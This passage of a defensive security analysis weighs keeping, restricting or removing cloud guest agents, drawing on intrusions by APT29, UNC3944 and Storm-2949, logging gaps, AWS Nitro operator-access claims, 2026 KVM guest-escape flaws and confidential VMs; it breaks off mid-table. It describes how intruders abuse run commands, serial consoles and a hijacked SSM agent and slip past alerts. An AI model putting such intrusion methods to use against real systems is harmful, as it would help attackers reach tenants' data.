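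Automatic updates also let the operator put new code into the guest as root at any time, the kind of access Wiz questioned in 2021. That is usually a good trade-off for a tenant who trusts the operator and mainly fears outside attackers. A tenant who wants to keep the operator out is better off removing the agent than relying on the operator to update it.

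## The case for keeping agents under strict permissions and logs

Most companies that rent virtual machines worry less about the cloud operator than about stolen passwords, unpatched software and mistakes by their own staff, and a guest agent can help with all three. Those who favour keeping agents accept that a command path with root access is dangerous if misused, but argue that a tenant who restricts and watches that path is safer than one who removes it and goes back to older ways of managing machines.

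### What the agent replaces

Without an agent, administrators usually go back to SSH or remote desktop, which need open ports. Companies often protect those ports with a bastion host, a hardened machine that everyone has to log in to first. Somebody also has to issue login keys, replace them regularly and delete them when people leave. Palo Alto Networks' *Living Off the Cloud* (2026), a guide to attacks through AWS Systems Manager, notes that Session Manager makes all of this unnecessary because it relies only on cloud permissions. The guide lists this as an attraction for intruders, but it also helps the tenant, who can withdraw a cloud permission in one place instead of having to block a copied login key on every machine that accepts it.

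Shared keys also make it hard to tell who did what. If five engineers use the same key and account, the machine's records show only that account. By contrast, a run command goes through the control plane, which logs the sender's cloud identity. The log entry is stored outside the machine, so a root user in the guest can't alter it.

A tenant who removes the agent needs another way to install updates and recover machines that nobody can log in to. The replacement will often be a different privileged program or a permanent administrator account, either of which could be as dangerous as the agent.

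### What an intruder can do after the agent is gone

Mandiant's investigators also argue that removing the agent may push intruders towards methods that the tenant is less likely to notice. Their *Azure Run Command for Dummies*, by Bataille, Vejlby and colleagues, describes removal as the most basic way to stop run commands, but warns that it leaves the intruder's cloud access in place. The intruder might then take a snapshot, which is a copy of the machine's disk at one moment, and read it elsewhere. Security software in the guest can detect a script that the agent starts, but not the control plane copying the disk.

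The warning is somewhat overstated. Mandiant's team writes that a snapshot would go undetected, but taking one is a control-plane operation, so Azure's activity log should record it and the tenant could set an alert. A snapshot also gives the intruder less than a run command does. It contains the disk but not the memory of running programs, and the intruder can't use it to change the machine or connect to others on the same private network. The argument is strongest for tenants who already monitor their guests closely, because other tenants would lose little visibility by removing the agent.

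### The campaign through service providers

Many companies pay a service provider to manage their cloud accounts. *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021) described intruders who broke into such providers to reach their customers. Mandiant linked the intruders to the group behind the SolarWinds attack, a group it now calls APT29.

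In at least one case, the intruders took over an account at a provider that had the right to administer Azure on customers' behalf. That gave them the Owner role, which grants complete control, on subscriptions that customers had bought through the provider. They then used Run Command to execute code as SYSTEM in the customers' machines without needing a Windows password.

In another case, the intruders used Run Command on many customer machines to survey them, steal credentials and install Beacon, a remote-control tool from the commercial attack-simulation package Cobalt Strike. They used Beacon to install a second program that started at every login. Run Command let them move from the cloud account into the machines, even where network rules kept those machines apart. They then used familiar techniques, such as copying the database of a company's user accounts and passwords.

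The same campaign shows that bastion hosts aren't necessarily safer. One provider managed its customers through such hosts. The intruders copied a network device's virtual disk from the provider's systems, much as Mandiant's later warning describes, and Mandiant believes they studied it to learn which machines could connect to customers. They then took over those machines and a customer administration account, and reached the customer through remote desktop, without needing a guest agent at any stage.

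Mandiant reconstructed the campaign from several investigations, but Jenkins and colleagues don't say what first alerted the victims. The intruders switched off logging on some machines and cleared the Windows event logs. They also connected through home internet addresses in the victim's country, or from an Azure server close to the provider's own, so an alert for logins from unusual places would probably have missed them.

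### The group that used serial consoles

A financially motivated group that Mandiant calls UNC3944, and others call Scattered Spider, used Azure's serial console in 2022. Mandiant published its findings on 16 May 2023, according to Wiz's *SIM swapping to serial port abuse* (2023).

Duo's *Microsoft Azure Serial Console Abused in UNC3944 Attacks* describes how the group UNC3944 sent phishing text messages to privileged employees and took over their phone numbers. The group then impersonated the employees to the help desk, which sent a login reset code to the stolen number. With an Azure administrator's account, the group opened the serial console, reached an administrative command prompt and downloaded several remote-administration tools. These were legitimate products with valid signatures, so the victims' security software raised no alarm. The group also tried to use Azure extensions, including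 ones that collect logs and back up disks, to learn more about the machines.

The group first got into a machine through the console, then used the remote-administration tools and an encrypted tunnel for the rest of the attack. Mandiant found the activity during an investigation and said the method avoided many of the usual ways of detecting attacks in Azure. The group used the method repeatedly, according to Mandiant's *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023).

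Microsoft's *Azure Serial Console Attack and Defense* (2023) explains why the console is attractive to intruders. Azure's network rules don't apply to it, nor does just-in-time VM access, which opens a machine's login ports only for approved periods. On Windows, requiring a guest password gives limited protection because some console functions work without a login. Anyone who can open the console can use these functions to list the running programs, restart the machine or save a program's memory to a file. That memory may contain passwords, although the intruder still has to get the file out of the machine.

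The same group also attacked AWS customers. Roddie-Fonseca's *Living off the Cloud*, which the training organisation SANS published as a guide for investigators, summarises a CISA report of November 2023. The intruders used Systems Manager to list the software on every EC2 machine, move between machines and gather data in one place before stealing it. They also turned on the EC2 serial console, which is off by default, using stolen accounts that had permission to change the setting.

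### The best documented recent cases

In May 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion by a group it calls Storm-2949, which used both VMAccess and Run Command. The group probably started a password reset for an employee and then persuaded that person, perhaps by posing as IT support, to approve the login prompts that followed. It could then change the password, remove the employee's phone from the account and register its own. The group did this to several people, including IT staff and senior managers, some of whom had powerful custom roles in Azure.

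Storm-2949 used VMAccess to create an administrator account on one machine. It then used Run Command to try to read a Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and other secrets, with a machine's cloud identity. This failed because the identity lacked permission. With another script, Storm-2949 tried to switch off Microsoft's antivirus software on several machines, installed the remote-control tool ScreenConnect and deleted traces of the attack.

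But most of the stolen data came from outside the virtual machines. One of the stolen accounts had the Owner role on a Key Vault, and the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets within four minutes. Microsoft believes these included the login for the production application that the group wanted most. The group also took data from databases, storage accounts and employees' files. Microsoft concluded that the intruders got little of value from the machines and used them mainly to look for more credentials. Removing the guest agents would therefore have prevented only a small part of the damage.

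Microsoft's Defender security products raised alerts on the machines, the cloud account and the stolen identities, and analysts used the alerts to reconstruct the attack. Defender's alerts for this kind of activity cover suspicious run commands and suspicious processes started by extensions. Microsoft doesn't say which alert came first or how quickly anyone responded, and it sells the products, so its report is better evidence that detection is possible than that detection stopped the attack in time.

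A tenant who restricts only Run Command would leave open a similar route into containers through ECS Exec, an AWS feature for running commands inside them. In 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole AWS keys and other credentials, checked that they worked and began exploring the victims' AWS accounts within 24 hours, according to SC Media's summary of research by Wiz. The group then used ECS Exec to run scripts in the victims' containers. It also stole data in bulk from storage buckets, databases and AWS's store for secrets, SecurityWeek reported.

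In all these cases, the intruders had valid cloud credentials before they sent a command, and none needed a flaw in the agent. This supports the view that permissions matter more than the software, but it probably also reflects which attacks investigators find and publish. Several of the reports come from companies that sell detection products.

### What the logs contain

A log of every command is one of the main arguments for keeping the agent, but in Mandiant's tests of a default Azure setup, the activity log did not include the text of scripts run through Run Command. The log entry shows the account that used it, the address the account connected from, the machine and the result. An investigator has to look inside the guest to find out what the script did.

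Roddie-Fonseca's more recent comparison reports the same gap and a second one. A managed Run Command appears in the log as a "write" event and doesn't always produce the "action" event that the original form does, so an alert for the original form alone can miss it. Elastic's *Azure VM Managed Run Command Created or Updated with Unusual Principal* (2026), a detection rule from a company that makes log-analysis software, exists partly for this reason. Roddie-Fonseca writes the event's name with "runCommand" and Elastic's rule uses "runCommands", so a tenant should test the alert with a harmless command first.

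AWS deliberately leaves the text of scripts out of CloudTrail, its log of control-plane activity. CloudTrail records who sent a command, when, to which machines and with which SSM document, but it replaces the parameters, which would include any script, with a notice that they are hidden for security reasons. This is presumably because scripts often contain passwords, which everyone with access to the log could then read. Palo Alto Networks' August 2026 guide still says that the cloud log alone doesn't show what a script did.

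Google Cloud is harder to compare because it usually runs code through a startup script stored in the machine's metadata. Changing the metadata is a control-plane operation, so the audit log should show who did it, though probably not the script itself. The script remains readable in the metadata until someone changes or deletes it. An intruder can restore the old script after the machine has restarted, but that creates another log entry.

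| Route | What the control plane records | Where the script or its effects may still be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Azure action Run Command | Sender, network address, machine, time and result | Script and output files in the guest |
| Azure managed Run Command | Creation or change of the command, as a "write" event | The command itself until someone deletes it, and files in the guest |
| AWS Run Command | Sender, time, machines and SSM document, with the parameters hidden | Agent logs and output in the guest, and any output saved to S3 or CloudWatch Logs |
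| Google Cloud startup script | Who changed the metadata | The metadata, until someone changes it |

The files in the guest are useful evidence but can be deleted. On Linux, Azure's agent keeps the script, its output and its error messages in a separate folder for each command. On Windows, it keeps the script and a status file that records when the script ran. Roddie-Fonseca warns that the Windows agent may delete the folder afterwards, so investigators should copy it early. Attackers can also have the script delete the evidence, as Storm-2949 tried to do.

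Azure keeps its activity log for 90 days by default, and a tenant who hasn't exported it can't recover older entries. If an intrusion began four months ago, there may be no record of how it started.

Azure's activity log records each serial console connection. The boot diagnostics log records what the user types, but a tenant can't export it to a separate monitoring system. Microsoft points out that the boot diagnostics log can also help an intruder, because it preserves any password that an administrator typed as part of a command. If someone uses the console on Windows to save a program's memory to a file, the machine's own records attribute the file to an ordinary Windows service and don't show that the console was involved.

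A tenant who keeps the agent for its logs therefore also has to collect records from the guest, starting before an intrusion.

### Making the SSM Agent obey another account

The SSM Agent can register machines outside AWS without using the EC2 metadata service. Mitiga's *Abusing the SSM Agent as a Remote Access Trojan* (2023) showed that an intruder could use the same process to register an EC2 machine with a different AWS account. The agent then took commands from that account, even after a restart.

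The intruder must already control the machine to use this technique, which helps them keep that access. Its main advantage is that it looks normal. Amazon signed the program, the tenant expects it on the machine, and many companies have set their antivirus software to trust it. The network traffic still goes to AWS. The commands come from the intruder's account, so they don't appear in the tenant's CloudTrail log, as Mitiga's researchers explained in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance.

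A hijacked agent does leave some signs. The tenant's own account loses contact with it, and the agent creates a folder on the machine under its new identity. Mitiga also ran a second copy of the agent alongside the original, which kept the tenant's connection working. This is easier to notice inside the guest because a machine should have only one agent. In a third variation, the agent connected to a server the researchers controlled, so its traffic didn't go to AWS.

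AWS responded that its systems were "behaving as designed" and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers can turn AWS SSM agents into remote access trojans*. A spokesperson stressed that the intruder must already have root access to a machine. This is mostly fair, because someone with root access could install many other remote-control programs. But one of Mitiga's versions of the technique needed only a privileged non-root user on Linux, and AWS's response doesn't address how hard the technique is to detect.

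AWS recommended that tenants send the agent's traffic through a private endpoint with a rule that accepts only identities from their own account or organisation, so that an agent registered elsewhere can't connect. The rule works only if the machine has no other route to the internet. Closing those other routes should also stop the version of the attack that uses the intruder's own server. Mitiga's other main advice was to remove the agent from antivirus lists of trusted programs.

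Roddie-Fonseca suggests an alert for the control-plane event that creates a registration code for an outside machine. The alert is worth having because few companies create such codes often. But it wouldn't catch the technique as Mitiga demonstrated it, because the intruder creates the code in their own account, so the event appears in the intruder's log.

Intruders can also use the agent to get from a server into AWS. On a company's own servers, the agent stores keys and temporary credentials that a root user can copy, as Palo Alto Networks explains. An intruder who copies them can act in AWS with whatever permissions the company gave that server. A tenant who connects its own servers to Systems Manager should therefore give them very few permissions.

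### Separate permissions for commands

The first control is to treat permission to send commands as administrator access and give it to few people. On Azure, this means finding every role that grants the permission, including custom roles, and then everyone who has one of those roles. Bataille and colleagues recommend regular reviews and publish a script for the search. People who only start, stop or resize machines can have a role without this permission.

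Strict permissions are effective against an intruder who steals an ordinary employee's account. They also limit what intruders can do with the commands they do manage to run, as when Storm-2949 failed to read the Key Vault from inside a machine.

The restrictions also have to cover the other routes to root, such as extensions and consoles. Very narrow permissions work only if the agent enforces them correctly. The download flaw that AWS disclosed in August 2026 affected versions of the SSM Agent going back to 2.0.767.0, so a tenant who allowed someone to use only that one download document may have given them a route to root for years.

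### Time-limited approval

Many administrators need to run commands only occasionally, but their accounts always have permission to do so, and an intruder who steals one can use it immediately. Bataille and colleagues recommend a custom Azure role that contains only the Run Command permissions and that administrators hold only for short periods. The tenant assigns the role to a group and manages membership with Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft service for temporary access. Administrators request access when they need it and lose it when the period ends. Just-in-time VM access is no substitute, because it controls only login ports and doesn't restrict the serial console.

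Temporary access works best when a second person has to approve the request. If administrators can approve their own requests with a password and a phone prompt, an intruder like Storm-2949, which had registered its own phone on the stolen accounts, could probably do the same. A second approver also gives the tenant a chance to notice a strange request. But approval is impractical for automated programs that run commands at all hours, and these often have the broadest permissions. For them, the tenant has to rely on narrow permissions and monitoring. Requiring approval can also delay emergency repairs, because the approvers may be asleep when a machine breaks.

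Requiring approval helps only if people don't permanently have the same access in some other way. For example, an administrator who has to request the Run Command role can skip the request if they always have the Virtual Machine Contributor role, which also lets them use Run Command.

### Alerts on what the agent starts

Every program on a computer has a parent, the program that started it. A script sent through Azure Run Command on Windows runs as a descendant of the guest agent, and Linux and AWS machines have similar patterns. Security software in the guest can watch for unusual commands that descend from the agent. A command that displays the current user's name is harmless when an administrator types it, but the agent rarely has a reason to run it, and intruders often run it first to check their access. Bataille and colleagues suggest that companies that hardly use Run Command could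 alert on everything the agent starts and then exempt the few scripts they recognise.

These alerts can also recover the missing text. On Windows, a setting called script block logging records the contents of PowerShell scripts, even when the sender has disguised them. Roddie-Fonseca recommends it for all Windows machines in the cloud.

The next step is to match the guest's records with the control plane's, so one alert shows the sender, the command and its effect. On AWS, each command has an identifier that links the two sets of records. Elastic's *AWS EC2 LOLBin Execution via SSM SendCommand* uses it to find commands that misuse the system's own tools. For Azure, Elastic's *Azure VM Extension Deployment by User* looks for users adding high-risk extensions and recommends checking which processes the agent started within 120 seconds.

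That rule covers only extensions added by human users, so it would miss an intruder using a program's stolen credentials. It also includes advice to check whether the user logged in with a second factor. The Storm-2949 intruders might well have passed that check, because they had registered their own phone.

The serial console needs a separate alert because the agent doesn't start its sessions. Elastic's *Azure VM Serial Console Connection with Unusual User and ASN* flags new combinations of user and network provider. Few people use the console in normal work, so it should raise few false alarms. Intruders may still avoid the alert if they use the account of someone who often opens the console and connect through the victim's usual internet provider. APT29 and UNC3944 are known to choose IP addresses near their victims.

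Guest alerts have two other gaps. Scripts that run as root can try to disable the security software, so the software should send its records elsewhere immediately and resist changes by local administrators. Microsoft recommends its tamper-protection setting for this purpose. Intruders can also create their own machines, as UNC3944 did in several victims' Azure accounts. Those machines had none of the victims' monitoring software.

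Attackers can also act before anyone reads an alert. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) describes a case, investigated by the security company Sysdig, in which intruders using AI went from stolen credentials to full control of an AWS account in less than ten minutes. They took over 19 identities and used the victim's GPU machines. An alert read the next morning would help only with the clean-up. Tenants who rely on alerts increasingly need automatic responses, such as suspending the account that sent a suspicious command.

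### When the identity system is compromised

All of these controls depend on the cloud correctly identifying who is sending a command, and some intruders have found ways around that. UNC3944 added its own identity provider, a system that verifies users' identities when they log in, to victims' Microsoft accounts. According to Mandiant, it could then sign in as any employee without their password or phone. APT29 stole a certificate that let it forge logins with much the same effect. In a case Datadog investigated, intruders with a key from a company's central AWS account created new users and disabled services that covered the whole organisation.

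An intruder with this much control can grant permissions, approve requests and edit the rules. The logs may also show an innocent employee as the sender, because they record only the account, which someone else may be using. This weakens the argument that agents tie each command to a person.

| Control | One stolen account | Identity system compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Separate command permissions | Stop commands if the account lacks them | Fail, because the intruder can grant the permissions |
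| Time-limited approval | Stops commands unless the intruder can get approval | Fails, because the intruder can act as the approver or change the rule |
| Alerts on unusual senders | Work if the intruder's account or network stands out | Unreliable, because the intruder can choose whose account to use |
| Alerts on processes the agent starts | Work while the guest's security software is running | Still work if the intruder can't log in to the monitoring system |
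| A setting in the guest that rejects commands | Works | Still works until the intruder finds another way into the machine |

If an intruder compromises the cloud's identity system, only the controls that don't depend on it keep working. Companies often use the same identity system for their monitoring tools, so an intruder who can impersonate any employee can also log in as a security analyst and close the alerts. Separate logins for those tools avoid the problem, though they are less convenient.

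The logs need the same protection. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, warns that intruders target logging services on AWS and Google Cloud to create blind spots. A tenant can send copies of its logs to a separate account that the ordinary administrators can't change. Investigators can use the copies to see which machines received commands, and therefore which ones to examine or rebuild, but the copies won't stop an intruder.

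## The case that removal gains little while the operator controls the host

Strict permissions and logs protect a tenant from people who gain access through a cloud account, but they do much less against the operator. Some tenants remove the guest agent for that reason. Sceptics reply that the operator doesn't need the agent, because the hypervisor runs underneath the guest. On an ordinary virtual machine, whoever controls the host can in principle read the tenant's data and change its programs from outside.

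### What the host can do to an ordinary guest

The host can read and change a guest's memory while the guest runs. The hypervisor keeps a table that translates the guest's memory addresses into locations in the host's physical memory, so it can find the guest's data there. AWS engineer Liguori says in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give their administrators full access to the system.

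The host can also copy the guest's disks, which are storage that it presents to the guest as drives. Operators commonly encrypt this storage, but they usually also run the systems that decrypt it. A tenant can add their own encryption inside the guest, but the key then has to be in memory while the machine is running, where the host can read it.

The host supplies the guest's virtual firmware and boot disk, so it can alter what the guest boots. It could add a program or a user account before the guest's security software starts.

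Finally, the operator can replace the guest's metadata, although this works only if a program in the guest acts on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-24516* (2026) describes a flaw in the guest agent of DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider. The agent took troubleshooting commands from the metadata without checking them properly, so anyone who controlled the metadata could run commands as root. A tenant who removes the agent, and any other software that acts on metadata, such as cloud-init, takes this power away from the host but leaves it the other three.

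### What a tenant's administrator can do without the agent

An administrator with broad cloud permissions has some of the same powers through the control plane, and so does an intruder who steals that administrator's account.

| Power | Operator, through the host | Tenant's administrator, through the control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Read memory | Directly, while the guest runs | Usually only by running code in the guest |
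| Copy disks | Yes | Yes, with a snapshot |
| Alter what the guest boots | Yes | Yes, by changing or replacing the boot disk |
| Replace metadata | Any of it | The settings, keys and scripts that tenants can edit |

Snapshots are the easiest alternative to a run command. Someone with permission to take snapshots and attach disks can copy a running machine's disk, attach the copy to their own machine and read the files. They don't need a password for the original machine, and Mandiant's warning that security software in the guest won't notice the activity applies here. The operator's disk encryption often doesn't help, because the cloud decrypts the copy for any identity allowed to use the key. A tenant can reduce the risk by managing the key separately and letting very few people use it.

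A snapshot leaves out the machine's memory, so it won't contain a password that an application fetches at startup and never saves to disk. Root access through an agent would expose that password.

Editing a machine's boot disk gives an administrator more control, but they usually have to stop the machine first. Administrators repair machines that won't start by attaching the disk to a working machine, correcting the faulty file and putting the disk back. The same method can add an account to a machine that has no agent. On a busy production server, somebody will probably notice the interruption.

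### AWS's claim that its staff have no way in

AWS disputes that its own staff have these powers. On hosts built on its Nitro design, AWS says that neither its employees nor its systems can log in to the host, read a guest's memory or open customer data on encrypted disks. Employees can maintain a host only through a limited set of logged management requests that don't return customer data. As a result, AWS engineers sometimes can't debug a rare fault where it occurs and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

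The AWS Nitro design removes the tools that an administrator would normally use. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) explains that separate hardware cards handle storage and networking, and that the hypervisor has no command shell or remote login. A public paper by AWS (2024) describes the design in more detail. Such papers let outsiders look for weaknesses in the design, but AWS wrote them, and they can't show that the machines match the description.

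AWS also hired the security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022 to examine the architecture and specific security claims, according to Redford's *Public Report* (2023). NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims. But the review had a narrow scope that excluded the Nitro hypervisor, its firmware and the services that control EC2, according to the French edition, NCC Group's *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (2023). The German edition, NCC Group's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (2023), describes a review based mostly on interviews and AWS's design documents. The reviewers did no practical tests and didn't review the implementation in detail.

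AWS's contract with its customers also states that AWS staff have no technical means of accessing customer content on Nitro machines. *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, an AWS statement reprinted by Global Security Mag, includes this service term. The term gives AWS a strong reason to keep its word, but a contract can't physically prevent access, and a customer can enforce it only after finding out about a breach.

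The newest evidence is a mathematical proof about part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to guests' memory, so the rest of the hypervisor can't reach customer data directly. AWS proved that the component's code keeps guests' data private and prevents unauthorised changes. Wilson reports that the proof is 330,000 lines long and was checked by computer. It is much stronger evidence than a design review because it covers the code itself.

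The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but not yet every part of the component that affects security. It holds only if the hardware and compiler work correctly. AWS launched the component in 2026 on machines with its Graviton5 processor, so the proof doesn't help tenants on other processors. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

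Even with a complete proof, tenants would still have to trust AWS to run the software it had proved correct. Liguori says that Nitro hosts accept only signed software from an authorised deployment service and that no employee can put code on them directly. These controls protect well against one dishonest employee but less well against AWS itself, which writes the software, signs it and runs the deployment service. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the independent security company Trail of Bits, says that users of Nitro's isolated compartments have to assume that the hypervisor is correct and not malicious. Users of ordinary Nitro machines have to make the same assumption.

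If AWS's claim is true, it weakens the sceptics' argument, because a dishonest employee would need the agent to get into a customer's machine. AWS presumably has internal controls on the service that sends the agent commands, but its claim about Nitro hosts doesn't cover them. A tenant who believes the claim therefore has more reason to remove the agent than one who thinks AWS can read the machine's memory anyway.

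The claim also doesn't cover the tenant's own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats keeping them out of a machine as a separate task.

### The Linux flaws of 2026

An outsider can sometimes gain the host's powers too. Many clouds use KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. In the second half of 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws, none involving a guest agent, that let a guest reach a Linux host's memory.

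The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes the largest demonstration on a live service. Researchers at Terra Security rented a virtual machine on DigitalOcean and used it to read about 127 GB of the host's memory, which on a shared server can include data from other customers' machines. They tested writing to host memory only on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory.

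The flaw was in KVM's support for nested virtualization, which lets a tenant run one virtual machine inside another. After a certain kind of reset, KVM kept using a pointer to memory that the kernel had freed. The guest could fill that memory with a false translation table and so reach any part of the host's memory. A security fix from 2022 had introduced the flaw. It affected only hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualization turned on, and many of the providers the researchers surveyed weren't vulnerable.

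PwnEscape, disclosed in October, was a vulnerability in the host's networking code. A guest can ask the host to fill in a packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. The host trusted the location the guest gave for the checksum, so a malicious guest could make the host overwrite part of the packet that the host had already checked. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) says the vulnerable code had been in Linux for about 18 years.

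The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, demonstrated a memory leak on the live service of Vercel, a web hosting company that had offered prizes for breaking out of its sandboxes. Each packet could return about 32 bytes of host memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Yibelo also crashed a host and ran code on it as root, but only in a laboratory. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files. Vercel rents whole servers from AWS and runs its own virtual machines on them, so the demonstration didn't test the Nitro hypervisor.

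Three other flaws depended on nested virtualization. In July, *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) reported that a guest could corrupt the host kernel's memory on both Intel and AMD machines. In August, Kim disclosed Zapscape, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the demonstrated attack could run commands on the host as root. *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a September flaw that gave guests on ARM processors read and write access to host memory.

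Nobody has reported criminals using PwnEscape or the flaw found on DigitalOcean. This is only mildly reassuring for the DigitalOcean flaw, because there is no published way to detect past attacks.

Tenants can't repair a host themselves. DigitalOcean fixed its hosts while they were running, so its customers didn't have to do anything, but that isn't always possible. OVHcloud had to protect tens of thousands of servers, with around one million virtual machines, against a flaw that might let attackers take over hosts. It accepted that the work would affect customers.

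### Why host access and agent access differ

The sceptics are right that the agent isn't the only way in, but host access is much harder to get. An attacker other than the operator needs an unpatched flaw and a guest on a vulnerable host. Google paid $250,000 for the Januscape flaw, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), which suggests that such flaws are rare and valuable.

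A flaw of this kind also exposes only one host at a time, and cloud customers normally can't choose whose machines share their host. The attacker then has to find something useful in a large amount of raw memory.

| | Attack through the host | Command through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Control of the host, or a flaw that lets a guest reach it | One cloud permission and a working agent |
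| Machines within reach | Those on the same host | Every machine the permission covers, possibly thousands |
| Result | Raw memory or disk contents, unless the attacker can also run code | The output of an ordinary script |
| Record the tenant can see | Usually none | An entry in the control plane's log |

The agent is also more dependable for an attacker. A run command is a supported feature, so the same script works on thousands of machines and keeps working after updates, while an attack on the host may stop working once the operator installs a patch. Stolen credentials are also common, and all the intrusions in the previous section relied on them.

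AI may narrow this difference. Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that the team found the underlying weakness within three days, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Experienced researchers still had to direct the work and test the results. Operators can use the same models to find flaws first, but attacks from guest to host may not stay as rare as they were.

The last row of the table supports the sceptics, because a tenant can investigate a suspicious run command but would probably never learn that someone had read the machine's memory through the host.

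### Who removal keeps out

On an ordinary machine, removing the agent helps most against an intruder with a stolen cloud account. The intruder loses the quickest way to run code as root on many machines and, in most cases, the only way to read their memory. Removal helps much less if the account can also take snapshots or change boot disks and the tenant hasn't protected the disks with a separate key.

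Removing the agent prevents mistakes and misuse by the tenant's own staff and software when their permissions are too broad. Tenants can usually get most of that benefit by revoking permission to send commands, and still keep the agent for updates and repairs.

Removing the agent does little to keep out a determined operator unless the processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the host can't read it. Removal does help against an employee who can misuse the command service but can't reach the hosts. Outsiders can't tell how many such employees there are, so this is a weak reason to remove an agent that the tenant otherwise needs.

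## The case for encrypted machines with no operator agent

On an ordinary virtual machine, the guest agent is only one of the ways the operator can gain access. A confidential VM blocks most of the others, because the processor encrypts its memory and the tenant can check which software it started with. But an agent that follows the operator's instructions can still read everything inside, so some specialists argue that a confidential VM shouldn't contain one.

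### How the processor keeps memory from the host

Confidential VMs depend on features of server processors, mainly AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. *Confidential VMs on Azure* (Perezvargas, 2023) explains that the processor encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key, which it keeps in a register that the hypervisor can't read. The data is unencrypted only inside the processor, so if the host reads the memory, it gets scrambled data.

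Encryption alone wouldn't stop the host from overwriting the guest's memory or moving parts of it around, so the processor also blocks outside changes and checks how the guest's memory addresses translate into physical locations.

The guest still has to exchange data with the host, which provides its disks and network. To send a network packet, the guest copies the data from private memory to shared memory, which the host can read. Only code inside the confidential VM can make private memory shared. Tenants have to encrypt anything sensitive before it reaches shared memory, for example with disk encryption.

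The guest also has to check everything the host sends. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs*, the host can alter a shared message while the guest is checking it. On Microsoft's hypervisor, Linux therefore copies each message into encrypted memory first and checks the copy. It also does not load device drivers that developers haven't adapted to a hostile host.

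### Why an agent undoes the protection

The processor decrypts memory for the guest's own programs, including the agent. The agent runs as root, so it can read practically all the data in the machine and send it out over the network. An operator that wanted the data could send a run command instead of breaking the encryption. Linux's checks wouldn't prevent this, because they catch malformed messages, and a run command is a valid message that the agent is designed to carry out.

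An intruder with a stolen cloud account could use the agent to run code inside a customer's machine. On an ordinary machine, the intruder could also copy the disk with a snapshot. But a tenant can encrypt a confidential VM's disk with a key that the machine receives only after attestation. A snapshot is then useless without the key, so the agent may be the intruder's best remaining way to reach the data.

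The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI makes a similar point about operators' services in general, including configuration and monitoring agents inside the machine. According to its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), if such services process the tenant's data, the tenant has to trust the operator's whole environment, and confidential computing loses most of its advantages.

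ANSSI is also sceptical of confidential VMs that have no agent. Researchers have regularly broken the protection over the past ten years, and processor makers don't promise that it will withstand someone with physical access to the server. The agency recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence but advises tenants not to rely on them against a hostile operator.

Removing the agent therefore means that an operator needs a hardware attack or an unpatched flaw instead of a supported feature. This protects the machine considerably better against a single dishonest employee, who may have neither, but doesn't make it safe from a determined operator.

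### Kuznetsov's objection to provisioning agents

Vitaly Kuznetsov, an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, is particularly critical of provisioning agents, such as cloud-init and the part of Azure's Linux agent that creates user accounts. These programs turn a general disk image into a specific machine at first boot. In *A long way towards zero trust*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Kuznetsov (2025) lists them among the things a tenant has to check before trusting a confidential VM. Even if the hardware, initial state, boot software and storage are all sound, a provisioning agent can still bring in untrusted data.

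One objection to existing agents is that they offer only all-or-nothing trust. A tenant might want to let the operator set the machine's name but not add an account with root access. The agents have no good way to accept one instruction and reject the other.

The agents also have no good way to authenticate the source of their data. Their settings come from the metadata service or a virtual disk, both of which the operator controls, and even an encrypted connection doesn't prove that the tenant wrote them. Kuznetsov adds that tenants can't easily make the agents use a source the tenants provide.

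According to a comment on Launchpad about a 2020 bug, cloud-init could accept a configuration drive at any boot, not only the first. If the drive contained a new machine identifier, cloud-init treated the machine as new and applied all the settings on the drive. The host can attach drives and restart machines, so it could have reconfigured a confidential VM long after the tenant had set it up.

Kuznetsov's solution is to run no agent ("No agent == no problem"). He prefers "specialized" images, in which the tenant has already installed the login keys. The host can read the image before the machine starts, so the image should contain the public half of a login key but no passwords or other secrets. The machine can fetch its secrets after attestation. It can also include its own SSH key in the attestation report, so the tenant knows which machine they are logging in to.

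### The five levels of attestation

In a typical attestation, the machine creates a pair of cryptographic keys and requests a signed report from the processor. The report contains hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the software, called measurements. It also contains a hash of the machine's public key and a random number, supplied by the verifier, that shows the report is new. The verifier is the tenant's own program or a service the tenant trusts. It checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values and uses the public key to open a secure connection.

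The processor usually measures only the firmware, because measuring a whole disk at launch would take too long. Each piece of software then has to measure the next one before starting it. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, define five levels by how far these checks go, and each level includes the checks of the levels below it.

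| Level | What the verifier checks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
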